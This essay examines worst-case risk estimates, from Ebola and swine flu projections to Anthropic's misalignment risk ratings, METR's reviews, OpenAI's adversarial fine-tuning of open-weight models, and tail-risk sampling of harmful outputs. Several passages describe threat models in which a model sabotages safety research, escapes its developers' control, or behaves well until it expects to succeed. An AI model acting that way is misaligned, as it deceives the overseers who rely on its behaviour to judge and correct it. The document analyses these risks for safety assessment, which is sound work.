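On 23 September 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimated that Liberia and Sierra Leone would report 550,000 Ebola cases by 20 January 2015 if nobody took further action and people did not change their behaviour. Assuming 2.5 real cases for every reported one, the total would be 1.4 million. The CDC estimated in the same paper that the epidemic would be almost over by that date if, by late December, about 70% of patients were in treatment units or safely isolated at home.

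Liberia and Sierra Leone had reported about 19,000 cases by 20 January, so the projection of 550,000 reported cases was about 29 times too high. People usually compare the 1.4 million with the roughly 28,600 cases recorded worldwide in the whole epidemic, nearly all of them in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. That makes the projection look almost 50 times too high, but the comparison is less fair because the 1.4 million includes estimated unreported cases.

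Most of the gap comes from compounding. The CDC thought that cases in Liberia were doubling every 15 to 20 days. An epidemic that doubles every 20 days grows 64-fold in four months, while one that doubles every 30 days grows 16-fold. A modest slowdown in September was enough to make a forecast for January far too high. That week, the World Health Organization projected more than 20,000 cases by 2 November if nothing changed. The actual figure was about 13,000, a much smaller error than the CDC's, though the projection covered a much shorter period.

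### Can a worst case that prompts action be wrong?

As defenders of the CDC's figure point out, the world did act, so the condition attached to the 1.4 million never held. But that doesn't prove the warning saved Liberia. President Obama had announced a large military mission a week before the CDC published. New cases in Liberia were already falling by the time most of the American treatment units opened, and the 11 units built by the US military treated only 28 Ebola patients, according to a 2015 New York Times count. Liberians had changed how they buried the dead and cared for the sick, and health workers had become better at tracing contacts.

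A projection that assumes no change in behaviour shows what a disease could do unopposed, but it is a poor forecast because people usually change their behaviour when others around them are dying. Imperial College London's projection of 510,000 Covid deaths in Britain, published in March 2020, made this kind of assumption, but critics later quoted it as a failed prediction. Britain locked down, developed vaccines and still lost more than 200,000 people, so a much higher toll without those measures is plausible.

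But if every mild outcome counts as proof that the warning worked, nobody can ever show that a warning was exaggerated. Some parts of a worst case can be checked whatever people did in response. The CDC's model also predicted about 8,000 reported cases in the two countries by 30 September, a week after publication, when the new measures had hardly begun. The countries reported about 6,000, which suggests that growth was already slowing and the starting assumptions were too pessimistic.

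Donaldson and his colleagues later estimated that swine flu killed about 0.026% of the people who fell ill, about a thirteenth of the 0.35% assumed in the worst case. At that rate, 457 deaths imply that about 1.8 million people fell ill, or 3% of the population, compared with 30% in the worst case. Antiviral drugs may explain part of the difference. Vaccination can't explain much of it, because it began on 21 October, the day before the government cut its worst case to 1,000 deaths. Most of the fall in the worst case came from learning that the virus was mild.

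That doesn't make 65,000 an unreasonable number for July 2009, because a worst case with a one-in-20 chance should be too high 19 times out of 20. But Donaldson's figure had no published probability, so nobody can say whether it was a sensible one-in-20 case or a one-in-10,000 one, and the two would justify very different spending. The government did lower the figure promptly, within seven weeks the first time. A worst case that nobody revises is more wasteful, because people go on buying drugs and cancelling other work for a danger that has shrunk.

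Journalists mostly left out the conditions attached to these estimates. In 2014 the New York Times ran the headline "Ebola Cases Could Reach 1.4 Million Within Four Months", which didn't mention that the figure assumed no further action, although Thomas Frieden, the CDC's director, told the paper he expected the response to prevent it. The Independent's *Swine flu outbreak cost UK £1.2bn* kept the words "worst case scenario" but reported that the warnings had "proved far too pessimistic", as if Donaldson had expected 65,000 deaths. It omitted the lower figure of 3,100, published on the same day. Much the same happened to RCP8.5 when researchers began calling it business as usual.

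Newspapers did not invent these numbers, but an editor with room for one figure will choose the largest. Officials can make it harder to report that figure alone by putting its condition and probability in the same sentence. For example, they could have said, "If nothing changes, there will be 1.4 million cases by January, but we expect far fewer because help is arriving." That would still have been alarming, and a reader in January could have judged it fairly.

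## How do AI developers and regulators treat the worst case?

British officials have written scenarios in which people lose control of AI, but the public can't read them. Most published assessments of that danger come from the companies that build the systems. Anthropic rated the danger from its own models four times between October 2025 and August 2026, and the rating rose from "very low" to "low". The company has not given a probability for either rating.

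### Four ratings in ten months

Anthropic makes these assessments under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets capability thresholds for its Claude models and describes the safeguards each threshold calls for. The four ratings concern misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. Anthropic lists several ways misalignment could lead to catastrophe. A model might undermine safety research, corrupt its successors, escape its developers' control, or interfere with decisions at other companies or in governments.

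The first risk rating came from a trial exercise, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) were moderately confident that Claude Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals and that it could not carry out complicated sabotage unnoticed. They did not think these two points were enough on their own, so they also examined each sabotage pathway separately.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, published in February 2026, gave Claude Opus 4.6 almost the same rating. It argued partly that earlier models had shown no sign of dangerous goals and that the new one closely resembled them. That reasoning is weaker when a model improves a lot at once. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) gave it less weight because Claude Mythos Preview improved on its predecessor more than any earlier release had.

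Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far and also its riskiest. The model was more capable than earlier ones and people let it work with less supervision, so any misbehaviour could do more damage. The company had also found errors in its training, monitoring and security. It thought these errors were harmless at this level of ability, but that its processes would not be good enough for stronger models. On 7 April, Anthropic expressed confidence in "an achievable path" to keeping risks low. Three days later it limited that claim to the kinds of misalignment it had already identified.

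| Published | Models | Rating | What the rating covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Mainly Claude Opus 4 | "Very low, but not fully negligible" | Misaligned actions that contribute to a later catastrophe |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | "Very low but not negligible" | Sabotage, including innocent mistakes when the stakes are high |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | "Very low, but higher than for previous models" | Misaligned actions, but not honest mistakes |
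| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and "Model 2", which Anthropic uses only internally | "Low" | Expected catastrophic harm from misalignment, but not honest mistakes |

The definition changed along with the rating. The new one excludes honest mistakes, which should lower the risk if nothing else changes, so the rise since February may be larger than the wording suggests.

### Why the August rating rose

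In the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company defined the risk as expected harm, meaning the catastrophic harm that misalignment would cause on average after safeguards have done their work. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, went through the argument claim by claim. Anthropic divides misalignment into the kinds it knows about, unknown kinds that would show up across most situations, and unknown kinds that would appear only in particular circumstances. For each of them:

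expected harm = probability that it exists × harm if it does × share of that harm the safeguards fail to prevent

Many of the arguments for low risk estimates depend on the claim that the models probably can't plan or carry out harmful acts without leaving evidence. Anthropic acknowledged that several other claims would fail if this one did. It concluded that its arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low", but chose "low" because it had become less certain. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026), the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents.

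Growing uncertainty can raise the average risk estimate even when the most likely estimate stays the same. In an invented example, the chance of dangerous misalignment is 0.1% and safeguards miss 10% of the harm if the models can't hide their behaviour, but these figures rise to 5% and 90% if the models can. The probability of an unprevented catastrophe is 0.01% in the first case and 4.5% in the second.

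| Chance that the models can hide | Most likely value of the risk | Average risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.01% | 0.10% |
| 10% | 0.01% | 0.46% |

If an analyst's doubt about the central claim grows from 2% to 10%, she should raise her average estimate of the risk more than fourfold, even though she still thinks the most likely risk is 0.01%. In the second row, about 98% of the average comes from the case she considers unlikely.

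Averaging the factors before multiplying them can also give the wrong answer. In the second row, the average chance of misalignment is 0.59% and the average share that safeguards miss is 18%. Multiplying those averages gives 0.11%, less than a quarter of the right answer, because the same hidden ability raises both numbers. Reactor analysts make the same mistake if they treat cooling and containment as independent when both need electricity.

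Anthropic's explanation therefore doesn't quite fit its definition. If the rating is an average over everything the company thinks possible, its new doubts should be included in that average, and its arguments supported "low" all along. If the company first settled on "very low" and then raised it one step as a precaution, the rating is closer to a cautious upper estimate than to an expected value. Either would be reasonable to publish, but readers can't tell which one Anthropic published.

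### What a verbal rating leaves out

The IPCC's "very unlikely" means a probability of up to 10%, and the lowest likelihood score in Britain's risk register means less than 0.2% over five years. Anthropic's reports don't define their ratings numerically, so two readers could agree that a risk is "very low" when one takes that to mean one in 1,000 and the other one in a million. The step up to "low" could be a doubling or a hundredfold increase.

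The rating also has no stated time period. If "very low" meant a 1 in 1,000 chance every three months, the chance over ten years would be about 4%, which few people would call very low.

"Catastrophic" can refer to very different amounts of harm. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) used the word for existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and left California's legal definition, which starts at just over 50 deaths, to separate documents. The chance of a catastrophe in the report's sense could be low while the chance of one under California's definition is much higher. Anthropic was also concerned with actions that would raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more, for example from 10% to 15%.

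The most important omission for a regulator would be an upper bound on the risk. A statement such as "we are 95% confident that the chance is below one in 1,000 this year" would let her compare the risk with a limit and see later whether the company had become more worried or only less sure. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its policy in February, it promised risk reports that "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but the ratings published that month were still given in words.

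There is a case for describing the risk in words instead of numbers. On automated research, Anthropic wrote that the probabilities were hard to assess and that its staff had not agreed on one. Some experts in the 1950s likewise refused to put a number on reactor accidents. A single figure might have hidden the disagreement among Anthropic's staff, but a range could have shown it.

Anthropic did publish ranges for another danger, a new biological or chemical weapon far worse than any in the past. It put the chance that a given well-resourced group tries to develop one at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1–10%, and the chance that someone then uses or accidentally releases the weapon at 5–20% per decade. Multiplying the low ends gives one in 200,000 per decade for each group, and the high ends give one in 500. For ten such groups, the range is one in 20,000 to one in 50, and Anthropic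 mentioned both ends.

A chance of one in 50 per decade is about 0.2% a year. Anthropic noted that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as Covid-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage, and it thought such a weapon could do at least ten times as much harm as Covid. At the top of the range, the expected yearly damage would therefore be about twice that of the Covid example. These figures describe the threat in general, before any judgment about how much Anthropic's models add to it, but they show that a risk described as "low" can still mean large expected damage.

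Mowshowitz thought even the top figure was too low, mainly because of the history of accidental releases. Anyone who disagrees with him can say which of the three ranges he has wrong and by how much, which would not be possible if the risk were only described as "low".

### What outside reviewers found

METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests advanced AI models, has reviewed several of these assessments. METR and an internal team at Anthropic both agreed with the level of risk given in the 2025 pilot, but doubted some of its arguments and evidence.

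METR was harsher about Anthropic's February 2026 rating of the catastrophic risk from AI that automates research as "very low". In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR (2026) explained that it did not think the company had adequately supported this conclusion. METR published the review in May in two versions, the second of which took account of changes that Anthropic was expected to make. The finding gave outsiders less reason to rule out a high risk, though it doesn't show that the risk was high. By August, Anthropic had raised its rating for automated research to "low" and was less confident in it than before.

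METR then reviewed two parts of the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the document and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed it but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. For the part on automated research, METR had much more access to unpublished data. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. That review appeared in November and described the models of 15 July, almost four months earlier.

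A heading in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarises METR's position as questioning the methodology while affirming that the risk is low. Mowshowitz himself welcomed how much Anthropic had disclosed in the August report, including embarrassing mistakes, but considered "very low" misleading at best and leaned towards "medium". He admitted that nobody has strictly defined these levels, so his "medium" has the same weakness as Anthropic's "low".

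One of his objections is that the overall rating could never have been "very low". Anthropic rated the risk that somebody deliberately builds misalignment into a model as "low", and the total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts.

He also doubted that safeguards were likely to limit the harm from widespread, undetected misalignment. If Anthropic has missed such misalignment, its checks have already failed once, and there is less reason to trust the remaining ones. Anthropic claimed only that mitigation was "somewhat likely" in that case.

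Mowshowitz was also worried by Anthropic's argument that its eight pathways were enough to assess the whole danger. He replied that showing you can handle eight problems you thought of in advance is little evidence that you can handle a ninth. Kaplan and Garrick would have added their row for "other" pathways. Anthropic did consider risks outside its eight, but judged them small partly because it had tried hard to think of more.

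His last main concern was that danger might arrive suddenly. A model able to predict that a harmful act would probably fail, and that getting caught would have serious consequences, might behave well until it expected to succeed. Years of good behaviour would then be weak evidence about how the next model would behave. Anthropic listed sudden changes with scale among the limitations of its own analysis.

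### How the thresholds were reworded

Anthropic has changed its capability thresholds several times and publishes each version with a list of changes. In March 2025 it split its threshold for automated AI research into two levels. The lower was full automation of entry-level research work, and the higher was a dramatic acceleration of AI progress.

By February 2026 Anthropic was finding it hard to show that its models were below the lower level. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that level, but conceded that the judgment was more subjective than it would have liked. Because the evidence was unclear, it prepared for the worse case, as an insurer would, and wrote the kind of misalignment assessment that a crossing would have required.

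Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a test of whether AI could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the speed at which AI improves, and in April Anthropic specified the second. The two differ because progress also depends on computing power. If half of all progress came from researchers' work and half from more computing power, doubling researchers' output would speed up progress by only 50%, which would not meet the test. Anthropic said the clarification did not significantly change the substance of the policy.

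In May the company revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. According to Mowshowitz, the new threshold covers only whether AI can replace scarce human experts. He thought this was a reasonable main concern but not the only route to disaster. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by 8 July, a week before the date the August report covers.

Both changes narrowed the question, and Anthropic chose the new wording for a test it had to pass itself. Neither change proves that Anthropic moved a limit because a model was about to cross it. Mowshowitz expects AI developers to rewrite a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act cautiously when a model looks dangerous without crossing one. He would accept looser rules backed by good evidence, but wants a much higher bar for changing them when a decision is pending.

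Anthropic describes a doubling of the pace of progress, the threshold for automated research, as an early warning. The danger it has in mind is a runaway process equivalent to scaling up AI between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold within a year. Crossing the threshold would therefore not mean that disaster was close, which is why METR could think both that the models had plausibly crossed it and that the risk was low.

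An early warning is useful only if it leads to action. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic commits under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy to pursue certain safety goals once models reach the threshold, but it describes those goals as "no hard commitments".

Anthropic has also excluded some attackers from the threats its security must withstand. Its 2025 standard for protecting models at first left out only highly sophisticated insiders working for a hostile state. In May 2025 it extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. As at a nuclear plant built to withstand a design-basis accident, the overall risk depends on how likely the excluded threats are.

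### OpenAI's worst-case test

A developer can also ask how dangerous a model could become if someone set out to misuse it. OpenAI did this in August 2025, before it released gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download. Once people have copies, the company can't withdraw them or stop someone from removing their safeguards. OpenAI would therefore have learned little about what a determined attacker could do if it had tested the models as it built them.

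In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried to estimate the most that the company's open-weight models could do in biology and cybersecurity if a skilled adversary modified them for harm. The modified models still did worse than o3, an OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" capability threshold in both fields. They might slightly increase the biological capabilities already available from other downloadable models, but they did not substantially advance the frontier. The result contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models.

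This is "worst case" in the computer scientist's sense, because the researchers assumed a capable adversary without asking how common such people are. It bounds the model's ability, which is one input to estimates of the probability of an attack and the number of deaths, but it estimates neither of them.

Even that bound is incomplete, because OpenAI's researchers could show that an attacker might bring a model up to a certain level, but not that nobody could take it further. Better techniques may appear while the weights are still in circulation. A worst-case test of a downloadable model should therefore be dated and repeated.

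The comparison with existing models is also reassuring only to the extent that those models are safe. If several developers each release a model slightly more dangerous than the last, each can truthfully say that it added little risk. Anthropic tries to address this in its policy by assessing both the risk its models add to that from other developers' models and the risk there would be if every developer behaved as Anthropic does.

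### What the EU's code asks for

The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Its voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explains how developers of the most capable models can meet their duties under the Act. The code's safety chapter names four dangers that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

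For each danger, a signatory has to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm. The estimate may be a probability distribution, a table or a single score, and words such as "moderate" are acceptable. A company could therefore comply with a rating much like Anthropic's, as long as the rating was based on both probability and severity.

Signatories must also define measurable risk tiers, based mainly on a model's capabilities, and at least one tier must be above any the company's model has reached. The company must explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risk acceptable. The code doesn't set a maximum probability of catastrophe, so each company proposes and justifies its own standard.

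The safety margin is the part of the code that comes closest to a tail bound. A company has to leave room for the possibility that its model improves after testing, that the tests missed some of its abilities, or that safeguards fail. Suppose a tier begins at a score of 80 on some test, and past tests have underestimated models by up to 15 points. The company should treat a model that scores 70 as having reached the tier, because its true score could be 85, but a model that scores 60 stays below the tier even if its true score is 75.

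The code requires an "appropriate" margin but doesn't specify its size. Anthropic's experience suggests why a fixed margin is hard to keep. The first version of its policy had a sixfold buffer, so that tests would give warning well before a much larger model became dangerous. In October 2024 the company admitted that it had not designed one set of tests to establish that buffer, and that its methods did not allow confident enough predictions to do so. It relied on rough predictions instead. Dam engineers also scale up old storms by a margin with little scientific basis, but the figure they use is public.

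### How governments' shared report handles unlikely disasters

The *International AI Safety Report* is AI's closest equivalent to an IPCC assessment. It reviews the research and leaves policy decisions to governments. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the 2026 edition, and more than 100 experts contributed. Over 30 governments and international organisations nominated advisers.

Their treatment of loss of control resembles what Sutton wanted from climate scientists. They describe the outcome and its severity, discuss which of the necessary abilities current systems have begun to show, and judge that those systems can't yet cause loss of control. They report that some experts consider such scenarios implausible, while others think they are likely enough to deserve attention given their severity.

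That is better than leaving the danger out because it is improbable. But a minister who reads the report learns that experts disagree, but not whether the cautious ones have in mind 1% or 30%. The expert surveys discussed earlier give very different answers depending on who was asked. The report doesn't combine those opinions into a probability, or tie terms like "unlikely" to percentages as the IPCC does.

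Bengio and his colleagues call the minister's problem an "evidence dilemma". If she acts early, she may impose rules that turn out to be useless or harmful, but if she waits for proof, the harm may come first. Waiting for proof of an unlikely disaster is more dangerous than it looks, because years may pass without any evidence and the first clear evidence could be the disaster itself.

### Few companies state how much risk they accept

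An estimate can't show whether a risk is acceptable unless someone has set a limit. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The totals ranged from 8% to 35%. Almost no company had stated a numerical risk tolerance, and few had named a capability level at which they would stop development.

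The scores measure what companies had written down, so a careful company with a vague policy would score badly. Some companies have since changed their policies, including Anthropic, which rewrote its policy two months later. But none of the later reports described here gives the missing number.

Stating a numerical risk tolerance would be uncomfortable for a company. If it accepted a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of an accident killing thousands of people, it would have to defend that figure in public, and perhaps in court after an accident. It would also have to produce an estimate precise enough to compare with the limit, so a rating of "low" would no longer be enough. The scorers calculated that a company could reach 52% by copying the best existing practice on every criterion, but hardly any company has a numerical risk tolerance to copy.

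## Can the tail of AI risk be estimated at all?

A company that accepted a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of disaster would need evidence that the risk from its systems stays below that limit. The simplest evidence is a run of tests in which nothing goes wrong, but such a run supports a weaker claim than people tend to expect.

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. For large n that is about 3/n, the rule of thumb applied earlier to reactors, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound is still about 0.3%. Showing with 95% confidence that p is below one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure.

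Rare failures add up when many people use a system. If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, a million queries produce one harmful answer on average, and the chance of at least one is 63%. At that rate, a billion queries a day would produce about 1,000 harmful answers. A developer who found no harmful answers in only 1,000 tests could not rule out 3 million a day at the same volume.

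The same arithmetic gives only a very weak bound on the risk of catastrophe. Four years passed after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 without an AI system killing a million people. If each year is treated as an independent trial, the 95% upper bound on the annual probability of such an event is 53% (3/n is a poor approximation for so few trials). The years also aren't alike, because the AI of 2026 can do much more than the AI of 2022.

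### Rare answers from language models

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. Safety tests often collect only one answer per question. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much such tests miss. They gave 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get around safety training, to five models with publicly downloadable weights. For each request, they collected one answer in which the model always chose the most likely next word, then 10,000 random answers. Another model judged which answers were harmful.

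| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one likeliest-word answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The answer a model gives by choosing the most likely word at each step is roughly its most likely outcome, and for four of the five models that answer was nearly always safe. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tied on these single answers, which hid a difference between them.

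Drawing 10,000 answers to every question takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, a standard method for estimating rare events. They built an unsafe version of each model by shifting its internal activity in a direction linked to harmful answers. They sampled from that version, then corrected for how much more likely it made each answer.

Suppose the ordinary model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version gives it once in ten. In 500 tries, the unsafe version gives it about 50 times. Each one counts as only 1/1,000 of an answer, because the ordinary model is 1,000 times less likely to give it. The total is 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives one in 10,000, the ordinary model's true rate. In 500 tries with the ordinary model, there would be a 95% chance that the harmful answer never appeared.

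The estimates generally matched those from brute-force sampling while using a tenth to a twentieth as many answers. The comparison can't test very low rates, because 10,000 samples with no harmful answers show only that a rate is below about 0.03%. Angell and colleagues left out requests for which brute force found no harmful answers, yet their method gives some estimates below one in a billion, which nobody has checked against direct sampling. The method can also miss a kind of harmful answer that the unsafe version rarely gives.

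Small changes in wording could greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safety training. Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobia, but a 19% chance when the question was reworded in one of these ways.

They then used 30% of the rephrased requests to predict the worst result among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. If one wording in 1,000 is dangerous, for example, a random set of 1,000 has a 63% chance of containing at least one dangerous wording. This calculation assumes that future queries resemble the tested ones, which was true here because both sets came from the same pool.

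Real use can differ from the tests. If 0.1% of real queries are of a kind the testers never tried, and the model fails on half of them, the true failure rate is at least one in 2,000, even if the tests found no failures. Attackers also search deliberately for wording that produces harmful output. Angell and colleagues add that their judging model makes mistakes and that a capable, misaligned system might produce harm the judge fails to notice. They tested single exchanges with models that don't reason at length before answering, whereas many AI systems now work through long tasks with tools.

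### A trial with 153 novices

Even a perfect count of harmful answers would not show how much harm they cause. One common worry is that chatbots could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied this in a laboratory, using a virus common in gene therapy, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent up to eight weeks on tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. A randomly chosen half could use the internet and the leading AI models without the companies' safety filters, while the others had only the internet.

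Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, but the 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI cutting novices' chances of success by three quarters or raising them 2.6-fold, to about 17%.

The trial was too small to support a stronger conclusion, because the tasks proved harder than expected. Experts and forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, their trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

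The researchers later pooled the results of all the tasks in one statistical model. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), and that there was an 85.5% chance AI helped at all. People with AI also got further through the procedures, leading at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

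A planner can use 1.42 as the best guess and 2.62 as the starting point for a bad outcome. Both figures cover only novices using mid-2025 models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, since models improve, users get better at prompting them, and someone could connect the models to tools that automate laboratory work. The number of attacks also depends on how many people try, which no laboratory trial can measure.

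### The chance that the argument is wrong

Since tests cannot directly confirm a tiny probability of disaster, anyone who reports one is relying on an argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that such a figure is only the probability of disaster if the argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

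P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a safety report calculates a one-in-a-billion risk of disaster, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed and, if it is, a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster. The possibility of a flawed argument then adds a risk of about one in a million, so the total risk is about a thousand times the reported figure.

One in a thousand is a fair, perhaps lenient, estimate of how often experts make serious mistakes. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis estimating that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the leading ones. In 1954 American weapons designers expected their Castle Bravo bomb to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had left a reaction involving one form of lithium out of their calculations.

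Ord and colleagues argue that a mistake in an estimate close to zero is more likely to have made the risk look too low than too high, because almost any other value is higher. The correction makes little difference to an estimate of 10%, and it lowers an estimate near 100%. They acknowledge that their own argument could be flawed too. Even if there were a 90% chance that it was, and that the report deserved to be taken at face value, the risk in the example would still be about one in 10 million.

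#### Particle colliders

Ord and colleagues applied the formula to a public fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth, for example by creating "strange matter" that would convert ordinary matter into more of itself. An influential analysis put the strange-matter risk below two in a billion for each year the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State operated. The analysis had about 30 steps. If each had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, far higher than the calculated risk.

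The safety case did have a flaw. Physicists were reassured that similar natural collisions had never destroyed the Earth. But people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so its survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. After correcting for it, they still put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion a year.

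Physicists assessing whether the Large Hadron Collider could make black holes that destroy the Earth used several arguments in case one failed. Any black holes it made should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should keep their electric charge, and then cosmic rays would already have made dangerous ones. If they lasted and lost their charge, either they would consume the Earth too slowly to matter, or black holes like them would already have destroyed dense old stars that astronomers can still see. Disaster would require all three arguments to fail. If the arguments are independent, that is much less likely than one failing.

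Ord and colleagues still thought the safety report did not settle the question. Suppose people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, and the safety case had a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance that the collider would destroy the Earth if the case was flawed would have to be below 0.15%. Nobody had offered an argument for a figure that low. Michelangelo Mangano, who had co-written the black hole analysis, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). A calculated number that small is irrelevant, because the chance of a mistake in the analysis is far larger.

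Arguments that an AI system is safe rest on much weaker foundations than particle physics. If a developer calculates a one-in-10,000 risk, but her reasoning has a 20% chance of being flawed and the risk would be 2% if it were, the total risk is about 0.4%, or 40 times the calculated figure. The chance of a flaw also limits what bound she can state. If she thinks her safety argument has a 20% chance of being wrong, she cannot be 95% confident in its conclusion based on that argument alone. She needs a second, independent argument, or some reason to think that the risk would usually be low even if the first one failed.

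### Attempts to model an AI catastrophe

Researchers have begun to adapt event trees and similar methods from nuclear engineering to AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed this work after a workshop with 22 experts. In one approach, analysts describe an attack step by step and estimate how many people would try it, how often, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage would follow. Experts judge how an AI model's test scores would change those numbers, and a computer simulation combines the estimates into a range of yearly losses. In another, analysts draw a network of causes, including defences, and specify how the probability of each depends on the others.

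The participants thought many current models may give only lower bounds on the risk. Analysts can model only a few scenarios, so the total leaves out the risk from the others. A lower bound can still help a government decide which precaution to fund first, but it cannot show that a system is safe.

Most models also treat their inputs as independent, which is rarely justified. An AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Five inputs have ten pairs that might be linked, and ten inputs have 45, so adding detail to a model soon requires more information than anyone has. Some participants preferred simple models for this reason. Jackson and colleagues also describe support for building several models on different assumptions. These might give different estimates of the total damage but the same answer about which precaution would help most.

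Checking the models is the hardest problem. An insurer can compare a flood model with flood records, but the catastrophes in these AI models have not happened. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking the models' parts instead, for example by comparing an assumption about how much AI helps novices with the result of a randomised trial. Hong's trial could rule out a tenfold increase in novices' chance of success from mid-2025 AI, but it couldn't distinguish no effect from a doubling.

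#### Imagining disasters and pricing them

A risk model can't include a disaster that nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined and those that nobody has imagined. It aims to move as many as possible from the third group to the second. One team would write detailed scenarios, and a separate team of insurance underwriters would estimate each scenario's probability and cost. The organisers would add the results to the running total, publish them and repeat the process.

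They took the idea from an American terrorism insurance programme, which asks insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical radioactive car bomb in Atlanta. Insurers know which properties they cover there, so they can estimate the cost of an attack that has never happened.

A scenario with a one-in-1,000 chance each year and a cost of $200 billion adds $200 million a year to the expected loss. Someone who counts only past disasters misses that amount. Detailed scenarios could also lower an estimate, if underwriters found that a frightening scenario depended on several implausible events.

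Carpenter and colleagues admit that their method can never measure disasters no one has imagined, and that analysts who have imagined many may become overconfident about the rest. They also assume that the average loss is finite, which excludes the fattest tails, such as the log-Cauchy cyberattack losses described earlier. Above all, the underwriters can use past claims and property records to price the risk of a bomb, but they have little to help them judge how often an AI system would escape human control.

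#### Crossing a critical level

In *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, Perrier (2025) proposed a more abstract model in which some quantity, perhaps the computing power used for training, varies at random. There is no loss until the quantity crosses a critical level, at which point the system jumps into a harmful state. Since a huge loss requires crossing that level, it can be no more likely than the crossing itself.

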